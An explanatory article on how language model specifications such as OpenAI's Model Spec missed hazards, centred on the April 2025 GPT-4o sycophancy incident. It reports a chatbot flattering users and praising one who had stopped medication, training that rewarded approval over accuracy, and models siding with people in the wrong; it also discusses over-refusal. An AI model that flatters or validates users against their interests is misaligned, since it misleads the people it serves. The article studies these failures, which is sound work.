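# Hazards that language model specifications left out until incidents exposed them

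## What a behavioural specification is and how a hazard can be missing from it

A behavioural specification is a developer's written account of how its language model should behave. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text, and the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. The specification covers, for example, which requests the model should refuse, whose instructions it should follow when they conflict, and how frank it should be by default. Wikipedia's *Model specification (artificial intelligence)* dates the practice to 2023 and gives OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude as the two main examples.

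Several serious harms got adequate rules or tests only after people had suffered them or raised the alarm. They include flattery that endorsed bad ideas, delusions that a chatbot reinforced, emotional dependence, conversations about suicide with teenagers, and destructive actions by agents (models that act through tools, for instance by editing files or running commands). Sometimes the people writing a specification had not thought of the hazard. But when OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering ChatGPT update in April 2025, its Model Spec already contained a rule against flattery. After a rule is written, several more steps must succeed before it changes what a model does.

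### Who writes the document and how it reaches the model

At OpenAI, any employee can propose a change to the Model Spec. Dozens of people have contributed text, and a group from across departments approves the final wording, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). The company writes the spec mainly for human readers (its own staff, users, developers, policymakers) and calls it "an interface, not an implementation". The text does not control the model the way source code controls a program.

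A specification reaches the model mainly through training. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) describes a plan to give the document as guidelines to the researchers and trainers who work on reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that method, people judge the model's answers, their judgements become a reward signal (a score), and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. OpenAI also wanted to find out how much a model could learn directly from the text. A later technique, deliberative alignment, does roughly this: the model learns the wording of the rules and practises reasoning about them before it answers. OpenAI's 2026 account says such techniques help but are "not a complete solution".

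A rule here means any single provision of a specification. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) assigns each rule a level of authority. Nobody in a conversation can override root-level rules, most of which are prohibitions. OpenAI can vary system-level rules, for example by product or by the user's age. Below these are developer-level and user-level defaults, which hold until someone explicitly changes them, and then guidelines, which context alone can override. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing. The level at which a specification addresses a hazard therefore matters, because an ordinary conversation can override a safeguard that is only a guideline.

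Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, calls its specification a constitution. The 2023 version was a list of short principles, some taken from existing texts such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Anthropic used them in a method called constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a principle, and then a model, instead of a human rater, judges which of two answers fits the principle better. The 2026 version is a long prose document written mainly for Claude to read. It explains Anthropic's reasons and limits absolute prohibitions to a short set. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) writes that OpenAI's document is based on principles and rules of action, while Anthropic's stresses character and virtue. An appeal to character may guide the model when it meets a hazard that no author foresaw, but it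 gives testers fewer definite statements to check.

### The path from hazard to rule to test

Safety engineers distinguish between hazards, incidents and harms, which people often conflate in everyday speech. A hazard is a state of affairs that can lead to harm under some conditions. For example, a pan of boiling water on a stove with its handle sticking out over the edge is a hazard because a small child could grab the handle. If a child does grab it, that is an incident, even if a parent catches the pan in time. The harm is the scald if the water spills on the child. The family can remove the hazard by turning the handle inwards before any incident or harm occurs.

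In a hypothetical example of a chatbot hazard, people photograph wild mushrooms and ask whether they can eat them, and the model sometimes identifies a poisonous species as edible.

Somebody has to notice a hazard before a developer can write it into a specification. That person might be a toxicologist whom the developer consults, an employee who forages, or a user who complains. Developers write some hazards down before they become notorious. OpenAI mentions two in the overview of the October 2025 edition of its specification: an assistant that deletes every file when the user says "clean up my desktop", and another that gives the wrong dose of a medicine.

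Next, an author turns the hazard into a rule. For example, the rule might tell the model not to confirm from a photograph that a wild mushroom is safe to eat, to explain why, and to suggest a local expert. "Be careful about food" would not meet OpenAI's standard for a substantive rule, which is that a reader should be able to take a realistic prompt and write an answer that a second reader recognises as clearly following or breaking the rule.

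Training then rewards answers that comply. This is the least predictable step, and OpenAI gives four reasons why its released models do not fully match the Spec. Training may lag behind changes to the text. It may accidentally teach behaviour that contradicts the text, which the company treats as a serious bug. It can't cover every situation that arises in real use. And a model may produce the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, and so behave differently in new situations. In the mushroom case, it might learn to refuse whenever a mushroom appears but still confidently identify berries.

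Training guarantees so little that the model has to be tested afterwards. A tester collects photographs and questions, runs them through the model and counts the answers that break the rule. OpenAI's Model Spec Evals, a set of test scenarios from March 2026, work this way, with a short rubric for each prompt so that a second model can grade the answer. OpenAI had begun collecting prompts for each principle a year earlier, and in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) it planned to keep adding new ones, especially cases found in real use. This is a sensible way to improve a test, but it means that some tests arrive after the event they would have been useful for.

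A test result has no effect unless someone has to act on it. A release gate is a check that a model must pass before users get it. For the mushroom rule, the developer might accept at most one false "edible" per thousand photographs and give a named person the power to hold back a model that does worse. Without such a threshold, the developer has to weigh a bad score against the launch date and all the other scores.

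Finally, monitoring tracks what happens in use, and a new observation can restart the whole path. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company withdrew a version of its o4-mini model in June 2025, less than a week after deploying it. The update was meant to improve the length of answers, but automated monitoring detected a rise in content flags. Monitoring caught a problem that the earlier steps had presumably missed. But it finds only what its designers have chosen to count, so a system that looks for forbidden content would not flag a polite but wrong answer about a mushroom.

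### Four kinds of gap

Suppose that a forager follows the model's advice and ends up in hospital. At least four different faults could lie behind the answer.

The specification may have no rule on identifying wild food, because nobody thought of it or nobody thought it important enough. The remedy starts with writing one.

In another case, the specification contains the rule exactly as worded above, but the rule is untested because the tests before release use only typed questions, with no photographs. Nobody knows whether the model follows the rule, and adding text to the specification would not help.

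A narrow rule covers only some forms of the hazard. Perhaps its authors had in mind only the direct question, "Can I eat this?", and the model handles that question well. But the forager chats for an hour about the woods and the weather, refers to "my chanterelles" throughout, and at the end asks how long to fry them, without ever asking whether they are safe.

The remaining case is a conflicting rule, where another provision permits the hazard or pushes the model towards it. The specification might also tell the model to give adults direct answers and not to lecture them about risks they have chosen. Both provisions are reasonable, but they conflict in this conversation. Levels of authority settle a conflict between a stronger rule and a weaker one, but they help less when both rules sit at the same level. OpenAI's October 2025 edition does tell the model to default to inaction when two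 root-level principles conflict. Writers can also resolve a conflict in the text itself. OpenAI cites the tension between its rules "Do not lie" and "Be warm", and resolves it by asking the model to be polite without telling white lies.

The forager's transcript could be identical in all four cases. To tell them apart, an investigator would need the version of the specification in force that day, the list of tests the model had taken and some record of the decision to release it. Outsiders can usually get only the specification. The faults can also occur together, since a narrow rule often comes with an equally narrow test. A model can also pass a well-designed test and still fail on one unusual photograph, so an incident does not prove that there was a gap.

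If a published specification doesn't mention a hazard, the text has a gap, but that doesn't show that the company overlooked the hazard. OpenAI acknowledges that the public Model Spec may not include every detail of its intended model behaviour. The company also relies on usage policies, product features and monitoring, which lie outside the document.

### The versions of the Model Spec

Any judgement about an incident depends on which version of the specification was current at the time. OpenAI announced the first two versions listed below in posts from May 2024 and February 2025, the next four in its release notes, and the most recent in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*.

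- 8 May 2024: a first draft in three parts (objectives, rules and default behaviours).
- 12 February 2025: a new structure, with a fuller chain of command, and release into the public domain.
- 12 September 2025: "root" as the top level of authority, and principles for agents.
- 27 October 2025: wider guidance on mental health, and a section on users' real-world ties.
- 18 December 2025: a section of principles for users under 18.
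- 18 August 2026: clearer guidance on relational interactions with teenagers and on false premises, and a section on capabilities and limits.
- 29 October 2026: reorganisation around five values (faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care).

These are the announced versions. In February 2025 OpenAI stopped promising a post for every update, so a small revision could be missing, particularly one from that spring. The changelog in the company's public repository would show whether one is.

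The October 2026 text looks very different from earlier versions. It drops most of the detailed guidance on style and calls the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant". But Mowshowitz compared it with the previous version and found the two similar in philosophy and in practice, with the hierarchy of authority fundamentally unchanged. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reported that OpenAI again described the document as a target that its models do not yet fully reach.

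### What prompts a revision

In its March 2026 account, OpenAI names four inputs that drive most updates to the Spec. The first is public feedback, including confusion about the text and failures people have seen in the models. The second is problems staff notice during development and testing, such as a passage that two sensible readers would apply differently. The third is changes in the company's higher-level safety and behaviour policies. The fourth is new capabilities and products, which have led to rules for multimodal interactions, autonomous agents and users under 18.

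The first input responds to something that has already gone wrong or confused someone. The second can catch a problem before release if the tests happen to provoke it. New products give the authors a reason to look ahead. None of the four is a systematic search for hazards that nobody has met yet. OpenAI could still be doing such a search elsewhere in the company, because it describes much of the writing as translating existing work on behaviour, safety and policy into simpler, more consistent text.

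The Spec is also deliberately kept close to the present. It usually targets a point about zero to three months ahead of current behaviour, and describes what the models already do or what the company has concrete near-term plans to implement. This keeps it an honest description rather than a list of wishes. But a hazard that the company knows about and has no immediate plan to train against has no obvious place in such a document. Some rules may therefore be missing more because the company lacked a remedy than because it failed to see the danger, and the published document would look the same in either case.

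## Why specifications centred on misuse overlooked harm to the user

People who list a product's hazards usually start by imagining how harm would happen. Suppose a safety team imagines a user who wants to poison someone and asks a chatbot how. The natural remedy is refusal, and the team naturally examines the single request, because it shows what the user wants. The team then adds other things a malicious person might request, such as malware or a stranger's home address, until it has a list of forbidden topics. It can test the model by sending a few requests per topic and counting the refusals.

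A team that pictured a lonely user, or someone talking himself into a bad decision, would list different hazards. The list would cover harms that develop over days or weeks, where refusal would rarely help. OpenAI's early specifications include some hazards of this kind, but they are organised mostly around misuse (use of a model by someone who intends harm).

### Forbidden content and risk classes in the Model Spec

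In the first draft, from May 2024, OpenAI gave the model six main rules: follow the chain of command, comply with the law, withhold dangerous information, respect creators' rights, protect privacy and avoid content unsuitable for a workplace. All but the first mainly concern things the model should decline to produce. The examples include shoplifting tips, help with multiplying a pathogen, and a mayor's personal phone number. The rules explicitly mention harm to the user only once, in a line about self-harm, which OpenAI put in the same rule as chemical, biological and nuclear threats.

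That placement treats a suicidal person as someone seeking dangerous information. Mowshowitz's earlier commentary, *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, proposed splitting the rule in two, arguing that one half was much more important to follow precisely and needed far more protection against workarounds. A reader guessed that this was the half about catastrophic harm and disagreed with the ranking.

When OpenAI (2025) rewrote the document the following February, it sorted disallowed content into three groups. The "prohibited" group contains only sexual content involving minors. The "restricted" group has four rules, on dangerous information, targeted political manipulation, creators' rights and privacy. The "sensitive" group has another four, on erotica and gore, extremism, hateful content and abuse. Seven of the nine rules mainly protect people other than the user, such as children, voters, copyright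 holders and victims of violence. The other two, on abuse and on erotica and gore, can also protect the user.

But in the same edition, OpenAI included a separate part on risky situations, where four of the five rules mainly benefit the user. These cover imminent physical danger, self-harm, professional advice and conversations about mental health. Most of the examples, however, show an obvious sign of danger in a single message or image, such as a gas leak, a beginner with a chainsaw, a plan to starve or a stated intention to die. The guidance on mental health is broader, but it is only a user-level default.

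The overview of the February edition also divides risks into three classes. "Misaligned goals" means the model pursues the wrong objective because it misunderstood the task or a third party misled it. "Execution errors" means the model understands the task but does it badly. "Harmful instructions" means the model causes harm by following instructions, and OpenAI's two examples are instructions for self-harm and advice that helps the user commit violence. The remedy for this third class is to refuse certain categories of request or treat them with extra caution.

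In April 2025 OpenAI added "misalignment" itself to the causes of misaligned goals. The October version (OpenAI, 2025) kept all three classes and replaced "extra caution" with "safe completion", which roughly means helping as far as is safe. Its overview opens with a set of red lines. The first forbids using OpenAI's models for severe harms such as terrorism, weapons of mass destruction, child abuse and mass surveillance, all of which require someone to misuse the model.

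OpenAI's release tests also focused on misuse. The company wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the safety tests that could block a launch were "mostly focused on direct harms performed by a malicious user". It also tested for hallucination and deception, but used those tests more to track progress than to stop a release. Deeply personal advice "wasn't a primary focus", because OpenAI had seen less of it a year earlier.

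### Sorting a hazard taxonomy by victim

A hazard taxonomy is a list of categories that testers use to decide which prompts to write and how to label the answers. *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (2025), a study of how hidden marks in AI text affect a model's behaviour, includes a complete taxonomy of 16 categories. The categories' wording comes from the prompt for Llama Guard, Meta's model for flagging unsafe messages. The table sorts the categories by the most likely victim.

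| Most likely victim | Categories | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Other people or the public | illegal activity; harm to children; hate, harassment, discrimination and violence; malware; fraud and deception; political campaigning; privacy violation; high-risk government decisions | 8 |
| The user | unauthorised practice of law; tailored financial advice; unauthorised medical advice | 3 |
| Either | physical harm; economic harm; misinformation and disinformation | 3 |
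| No definite victim | adult content; sexual content | 2 |

Some of these placements are debatable. A child can be the user, for example, and moving that category to "either" would change the first count to seven. But under any reasonable sorting, only a minority of the categories belong to the user, and the three that clearly do all concern advice that normally comes from a licensed professional. None of the 16 names emotional dependence, flattery or a worsening delusion. A tester who had already thought of delusions might fit them under misinformation.

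The template also limits the judging model to assessing the chatbot's last message. A long conversation in which every message is acceptable would therefore pass, even if the conversation as a whole did harm.

*AILuminate* (2025), a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, uses a broader taxonomy. It has 12 hazard categories in three classes, one of which, nonphysical hazards, expressly includes psychological damage. But the benchmark's prompts are designed to elicit "dangerous, illegal, or undesirable behavior", and a user who gradually comes to harm does not write prompts with that aim.

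### Content moderation and catastrophic risk

The vocabulary of these lists suggests that they draw heavily on content moderation. A moderator at a social network decides whether a post can stay up by checking it against categories of bad content. This works reasonably well because a threat or a stolen photograph is usually recognisable on its own. OpenAI's "prohibited", "restricted" and "sensitive" content and Llama Guard's "unsafe content categories" apply the same approach to chatbots. In a conversation, however, the meaning of an answer depends much more on who is reading it and what came before.

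Test-builders then reinforced the categories. *The Responsible Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet* (2024), a review of tools for developers, describes a group of safety benchmarks as "top-down", meaning that their makers define the hazards and then find or write prompts to match. Any hazard missing from the categories will also be missing from the prompts, so good scores provide no information about it. As an alternative, the review mentions letting red teamers (people who try to provoke bad behaviour) come up with their own categories and standardising them afterwards. This could turn up new hazards, though red teamers who think of themselves as attackers may still mostly find attacks.

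Comparing lists of hazards doesn't reliably show what they leave out either. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) describes a new taxonomy, developed over ten weeks because the existing ones had gaps and did not fit its purpose. The paper then compares this taxonomy with 17 others and finds similar categories. The agreement among these 18 lists might mean that they cover the important hazards, or that the people who wrote them had read each other's work and pictured the same malicious user.

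Research on catastrophic risk contributed a second set of concerns. OpenAI checked whether releasing its most advanced models could cause severe harm through, for example, cyberattacks or biological weapons. These tests deal with rare events that could hurt a great many people, so a harm that affects one user at a time does not meet their threshold, however common it is. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that in April 2025 OpenAI even stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. Keeping that category would probably not have helped much, because mass manipulation suggests an organised campaign, and a chatbot can agree too readily with one person without anyone organising it.

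Researchers who study catastrophic risk also worry about models that deceive people or pursue their own goals. The safety literature therefore had well-developed accounts of dangerous users and dangerous models. Neither account fits very well when a well-meaning user and an obliging model together make the user's situation worse.

### How a user who asks for nothing forbidden passes through

A hypothetical man falls out with his sister over their mother's will and discusses the dispute with a chatbot every evening for a month. He pastes in her messages, asks whether he is overreacting, and gets help with his replies. The chatbot's responses are sympathetic each time. By the end of the month he has cut off his whole family, partly because he consulted only the chatbot and its responses kept affirming that he was right.

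A content filter would have found nothing to block in this case, and a refusal at any point would have been strange. The three risk classes of 2025 also fit the case poorly. The model understood the task, so on an ordinary reading its goals were not misaligned. It made no obvious factual mistake, and nobody gave it a harmful instruction. One could argue that a model trained to win approval has a misaligned goal, and the April wording allows that reading. But OpenAI's suggested remedies for misaligned goals were to follow the chain of command carefully and to ask clarifying questions about the user's intent. Neither would have helped the man, whose intent was clear.

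Experimental evidence suggests that testers miss risks when they ignore who the user is. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro questions about health and personal finance that were based on Reddit posts but contained no personal details. Professionals in health care and financial advice then invented clients with low, medium or high vulnerability, based on factors such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. Another model scored the safety of every answer from 1 to 7, once without the client's profile and once with it.

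Without the profile, the answers scored about 5, which counts as safe. With it, the same answers scored 5 to 6 for clients with low vulnerability but only 3, "somewhat unsafe", for those with high vulnerability. The gap appeared in both subjects and all three models.

Adding users' circumstances to their questions did not fully close the gap. The researchers added up to five facts about the user to each question, starting in one version with the facts that users thought they were most likely to disclose, and in another with those that professionals considered most relevant. The gap remained in both versions. The exact scores are uncertain because a model assigned them, and the researchers did not validate its judgments at scale against human experts. The direction of the result is still plausible, because advice to fast for a day is harmless for most people but dangerous for someone with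 an eating disorder.

This experiment tested single answers, so it did not capture the slow build-up in the man's case. Training has a similar limitation. According to *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), most alignment and safety procedures use short, single-prompt examples of harmful requests and give feedback on isolated responses. That study covers long conversations, but its users are still adversaries who keep pressing for something harmful.

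By August 2026 some testers were checking for harm to the user as well as misuse. *WildSEEK* (2026), an evaluation of how models answer people looking for information, checks for flattery, uncritical agreement, missing referrals to professionals, and answers that give the model human-like emotions. It also tests whether an answer is safe by default for children, elderly people, people with mental illness and people in financial difficulty. It assumes that the model knows nothing about the user beyond the cues in the query.

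### The case for concentrating on misuse

There are strong reasons to prioritise misuse. A single answer that helps someone make a biological weapon could contribute to thousands of deaths, and nobody can take it back. Attackers also look for weak points, so rules against misuse have to withstand much more pressure than rules that protect cooperative users. Finally, a tester can usually tell whether a model refused, but it is much harder to tell whether a month of sympathetic conversation was good for a user.

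OpenAI also considered users in distress. Its account of the April 2025 release says that it tested answers in "high-stakes situations", such as questions about suicide or health. This is evidence that developers did not think only of malicious users, but it is consistent with the narrower claim that they looked for vulnerability mainly in recognisable topics. Benchmarks for emotional reliance came later, in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, published in October 2025.

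The main objection in principle is paternalism. Adults are entitled to make risky choices, and a company that decides what is good for hundreds of millions of people has a troubling amount of power over them. In the February 2025 edition, OpenAI gave the wish to "avoid being paternalistic" as one reason for making as many rules as possible mere guidelines. It also told the model to refuse only when the chain of command required it.

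Over-refusal also causes practical problems. A shopkeeper who wants to know how thieves operate needs an answer, and OpenAI's examples treat a refusal as a violation. Refusing can even hurt a vulnerable user. The violations in the February edition include a reply to a suicidal user in which the model expresses discomfort and changes the subject.

These are good arguments against refusing more often or overriding people's decisions, but they are much weaker against a model that disagrees with the user. The man with the inheritance dispute did not ask for flattery, and he would have been just as free to decide if the model had pointed out that it had only his side of the story. OpenAI had already accepted this in principle, since the February edition allows polite pushback against requests that run counter to the user's interests, provided the model respects the user's final decision.

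Some critics think that OpenAI protects adults too little. After the company launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026, Elgan (2026) argued in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* that OpenAI had shown it could switch off harmful features and was choosing to leave them on for adults. The launch does show that more protection is technically possible. Whether adults should get it depends on the feature. Many would resent tighter limits on violent or sexual content, but few would lose much if the model were barred from suggesting that it had feelings for them, as the teen version is.

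### The risk classes of October 2026

OpenAI replaced the three risk classes in October 2026. Mowshowitz lists the new ones as third-party manipulation, failures originating with GPT, and harmful instructions from users or developers. The class for failures originating with GPT covers much of the old "misaligned goals" and "execution errors", which Mowshowitz would have preferred to keep separate.

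The merger is probably an improvement for users who ask for nothing forbidden. Excessive agreement no longer has to count as a misunderstood or botched task, because the merged class covers failures that start with the model. But the classes still sort risks by their source rather than by whom they harm, so an author who uses them to look for hazards is not prompted to consider the user as a victim.

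The five values around which OpenAI reorganised the text do more to address harm to the user. In Newsroom America's summary, minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions, and care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. The model should also not adopt a one-sided perspective merely because it thinks the user would like to hear it, which comes close to describing what went wrong for the man and his sister.

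These provisions may not be very firm. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the rules remain defaults that users and developers can change, with fixed limits only where people need protection. OpenAI also continues to warn against paternalism. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, it describes a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise that possibility and help the user reflect, but it should not treat its prediction as a decision the user has already made. Under this guidance, the model could have asked the man whether he wanted to wait a day before writing to his sister, and would have helped him write the message if he said no.

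## Sycophancy: a written rule that no release test enforced

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please or agree with the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. The best-known incident began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The rollout finished the next day, and users complained almost at once. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that one of them mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT answered that the idea had potential.

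Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists several replies that were more worrying. When one user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." These are users' own reports, and some of the users were probably trying to provoke the model. But OpenAI described the fault in similar terms, writing that the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

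Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes such edits as easy to make but less effective than further training. On Monday 28 April, the company began returning all users to an earlier version, a process that took about 24 hours. It published a short statement that week and a detailed post-mortem on 2 May.

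The rollback only partly fixed the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version, from late March, was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates made ChatGPT too flattering, but the company did not want to lose the March version's gains in maths, science and coding. Hundreds of millions of people therefore went back to a model with the same fault, presumably in a milder form. OpenAI replaced it as the default in August.

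### The rule in the February 2025 Spec

In the February 2025 Model Spec, under the heading "Don't be sycophantic", OpenAI wrote that the model exists to help users, not to flatter them or always take their side. On objective questions, the facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question. On subjective ones, such as a request for a critique of the user's work, the model should give constructive feedback and act as a "firm sounding board" instead of "a sponge that doles out praise".

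The rule is a user-level default, so a user can lift it, for instance by asking for only praise. Its general wording clearly covers the cereal cafe, but its worked examples are much tamer than the replies that alarmed people in April. They concern a definition of the electoral college, a haiku about a fast-food meal, and whether the model prefers the current president or the former one. None involves a user who is about to do something dangerous and wants encouragement.

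The same edition also allowed "white lies" when necessary to be a good conversational partner. In OpenAI's example of a lie that goes too far, a man who has cheated on his girlfriend asks whether she will forgive him, and the model assures him that she will. A model could still have learned from this passage that some comforting falsehoods are acceptable.

The rule's examples were a little narrow, and another provision conflicted slightly with it, but the main gap was the lack of testing. OpenAI admitted in its post-mortem that the Spec explicitly discouraged the behaviour and that no evaluation before deployment specifically tracked it. Better examples might have improved the training, but they would not have stopped this release, because no test checked the model against the Spec.

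### How thumbs-up data outweighed the main reward

OpenAI trains an update first on examples of ideal answers and then with reinforcement learning that combines several reward signals. These signals reflect, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and in line with the Spec, and whether users like it. The signals and their weights shape the model's behaviour.

The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI considers this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But combined with other changes, it weakened the "primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI has not published the weights or described the primary signal in detail, but an example with invented scores shows how this can happen.

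Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. The main signal gives a balanced reply 0.8 and a flattering reply 0.5. User feedback gives the balanced reply 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. If user feedback makes up a share *w* of the total weight, the balanced reply scores 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.5*w* and the flattering reply scores 0.5(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w*. The flattering reply scores higher when *w* is above 3/7, or about 43%.

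| Weight of user feedback | Balanced reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 25% | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| 43% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.70 |

The main signal scores the balanced reply higher by the same margin in the last row as in the first. The flattering reply wins in the last row because the developer added a second signal and gave it enough weight to outweigh the main one, without anyone deciding to reward flattery.

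The example also shows why testing each change separately can mislead. If two teams each propose a new signal with 25% of the weight, and both signals favour flattery as user feedback does, the balanced reply wins comfortably when either signal is added alone but loses when both are. OpenAI gave a similar explanation, saying that the changes to feedback, memory and training data had each looked beneficial individually but together may have made the model more sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a simpler cause, that OpenAI had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked. The two accounts are compatible, and OpenAI called its own an early assessment.

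There is probably no single weight at which a model turns sycophantic, because real training involves many prompts and many kinds of answer. But reinforcement learning keeps pushing the model towards whatever scores higher, so a small difference in reward can become a large difference in behaviour.

### What each check could see

OpenAI's offline evaluations run a model on fixed sets of prompts and score its maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. The April results generally looked good, but none of these tests measured sycophancy. Some OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as a model mirroring its user, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

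A basic sycophancy test would not have been hard to build. A tester can ask the same question twice, once with the user's opinion attached, and check whether the answer changes. This tests almost exactly what the Spec's rule on objective questions requires. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, and Georgetown Law points to two public datasets. Such tests would have given OpenAI a score to consider, though they mostly measure agreement with explicit claims and might have missed the reply about the radio signals, which praised the user without endorsing a particular fact.

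Expert testers, who talk to a model at length before release, were the only check that detected a possible problem. Some said the model "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and some worried more about the change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, describe a more specific warning from the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, which found the model too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy, which would mean that some staff had identified the hazard by name before the launch.

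In an A/B test, a company gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their behaviour with everyone else's. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Users preferred the new version and were more likely to come back to it daily. The test measured whether people liked the model, but not whether its advice was good for them. OpenAI had also trained the model partly on users' ratings and then used similar ratings to check the result, so a model that had learned to win approval with flattery would do well in both training and testing.

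The safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly concerned malicious users and certain high-stakes topics. A flattering answer about a cafe fell outside them. OpenAI does red teaming and catastrophic-risk testing only for its most advanced models and risky new products. It expected this update to be "fairly subtle", so the update may not have qualified for either.

### Why the testers' doubts lost

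OpenAI had to weigh good test results and a favourable A/B test against what it called the "subjective flags" of its testers. It launched the model, and a week later said the decision was "the wrong call".

The decision to release is understandable. No rule made a behavioural problem a reason to stop a launch, so the testers would have had to persuade their colleagues that a vague unease outweighed the numbers from real users. A sycophancy test would have strengthened their case even without a formal threshold, because they could have shown that the new version agreed with wrong claims more often than the old one.

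Commercial incentives favored the same outcome. By April 2025, the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure for the ChatGPT team. Georgetown Law also reports that many safety researchers had left over the previous year and that OpenAI had cut the time and resources for safety testing. These changes may have made testing less thorough in general, but they are weaker evidence about this particular failure, because some people at OpenAI noticed the problem and the company overruled them.

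### Whether people prefer agreement

OpenAI's explanation assumes that users reward agreement. Sharma, Tong and colleagues had tested this idea 18 months before the incident, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They began by showing that five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta gave way to users. When a user questioned an answer and asked whether the assistant was sure, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

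To look for a cause of sycophancy, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset in which people had chosen the more helpful of each pair. GPT-4 labelled the answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's views, and a statistical model estimated how each feature affected people's choices. Agreement with the user was consistently one of the best predictors, but its effect was modest. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. People also favoured truthful answers.

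In another experiment, Sharma and colleagues took 266 misconceptions and, for each one, compared a persuasive answer that agreed with the user against answers that corrected the error. They first used the preference model from Claude 2's training, a program that scores answers in place of human raters. It scored the sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the error usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45% of the time. Human raters also tended to prefer the explained corrections, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These raters did not hold the misconceptions and could not look anything up, so the experiment measured how easily a persuasive falsehood fools people more than how much they enjoy hearing that they are right.

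In more recent work, the link between human ratings and flattery looks weaker and less consistent. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated appropriate from inappropriate agreement, since a model should agree with a user who is right. For each of three datasets of human choices, it took the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable than its rival and subtracted the share in which it was less agreeable. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in the Anthropic dataset, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote on answers, and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which draws on annotators in five countries. Ties were the most common result in all three, and the preference for agreement was often strongest where agreement was appropriate.

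Chatbot Arena's votes come from ordinary users of an open site, so they probably resemble ChatGPT's thumbs data most closely. When those users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, the margin in favour of agreement rose to 23.4 points. In Community Alignment, the margin for the same kind of claim was slightly negative. User ratings may therefore be a reasonable guide to most answers but a poor one in personal disputes, where OpenAI's release tests were also weak.

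### Effects on users

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 models endorsed something the user had done or planned to do. Across 11,587 prompts, the models did so 49% more often than people did. The prompts included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had ruled against every one of these posters, but the models sided with them 51% of the time on average. Reddit users may have misjudged some of these cases, but probably not half of them.

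The researchers also ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two, people imagined themselves in such a dilemma and read either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic reply. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with one of two chatbots over eight turns. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects in the imagined dilemmas were larger.

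A neutral, machine-like tone did not significantly reduce the effect, so removing gushing language would probably not be enough to fix the problem. Participants also rated the sycophantic answers as better and were more willing to use that model again, so an A/B test would favour it. An earlier version of the paper by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) suggests one reason for the harm: the sycophantic chatbot was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider their point of view.

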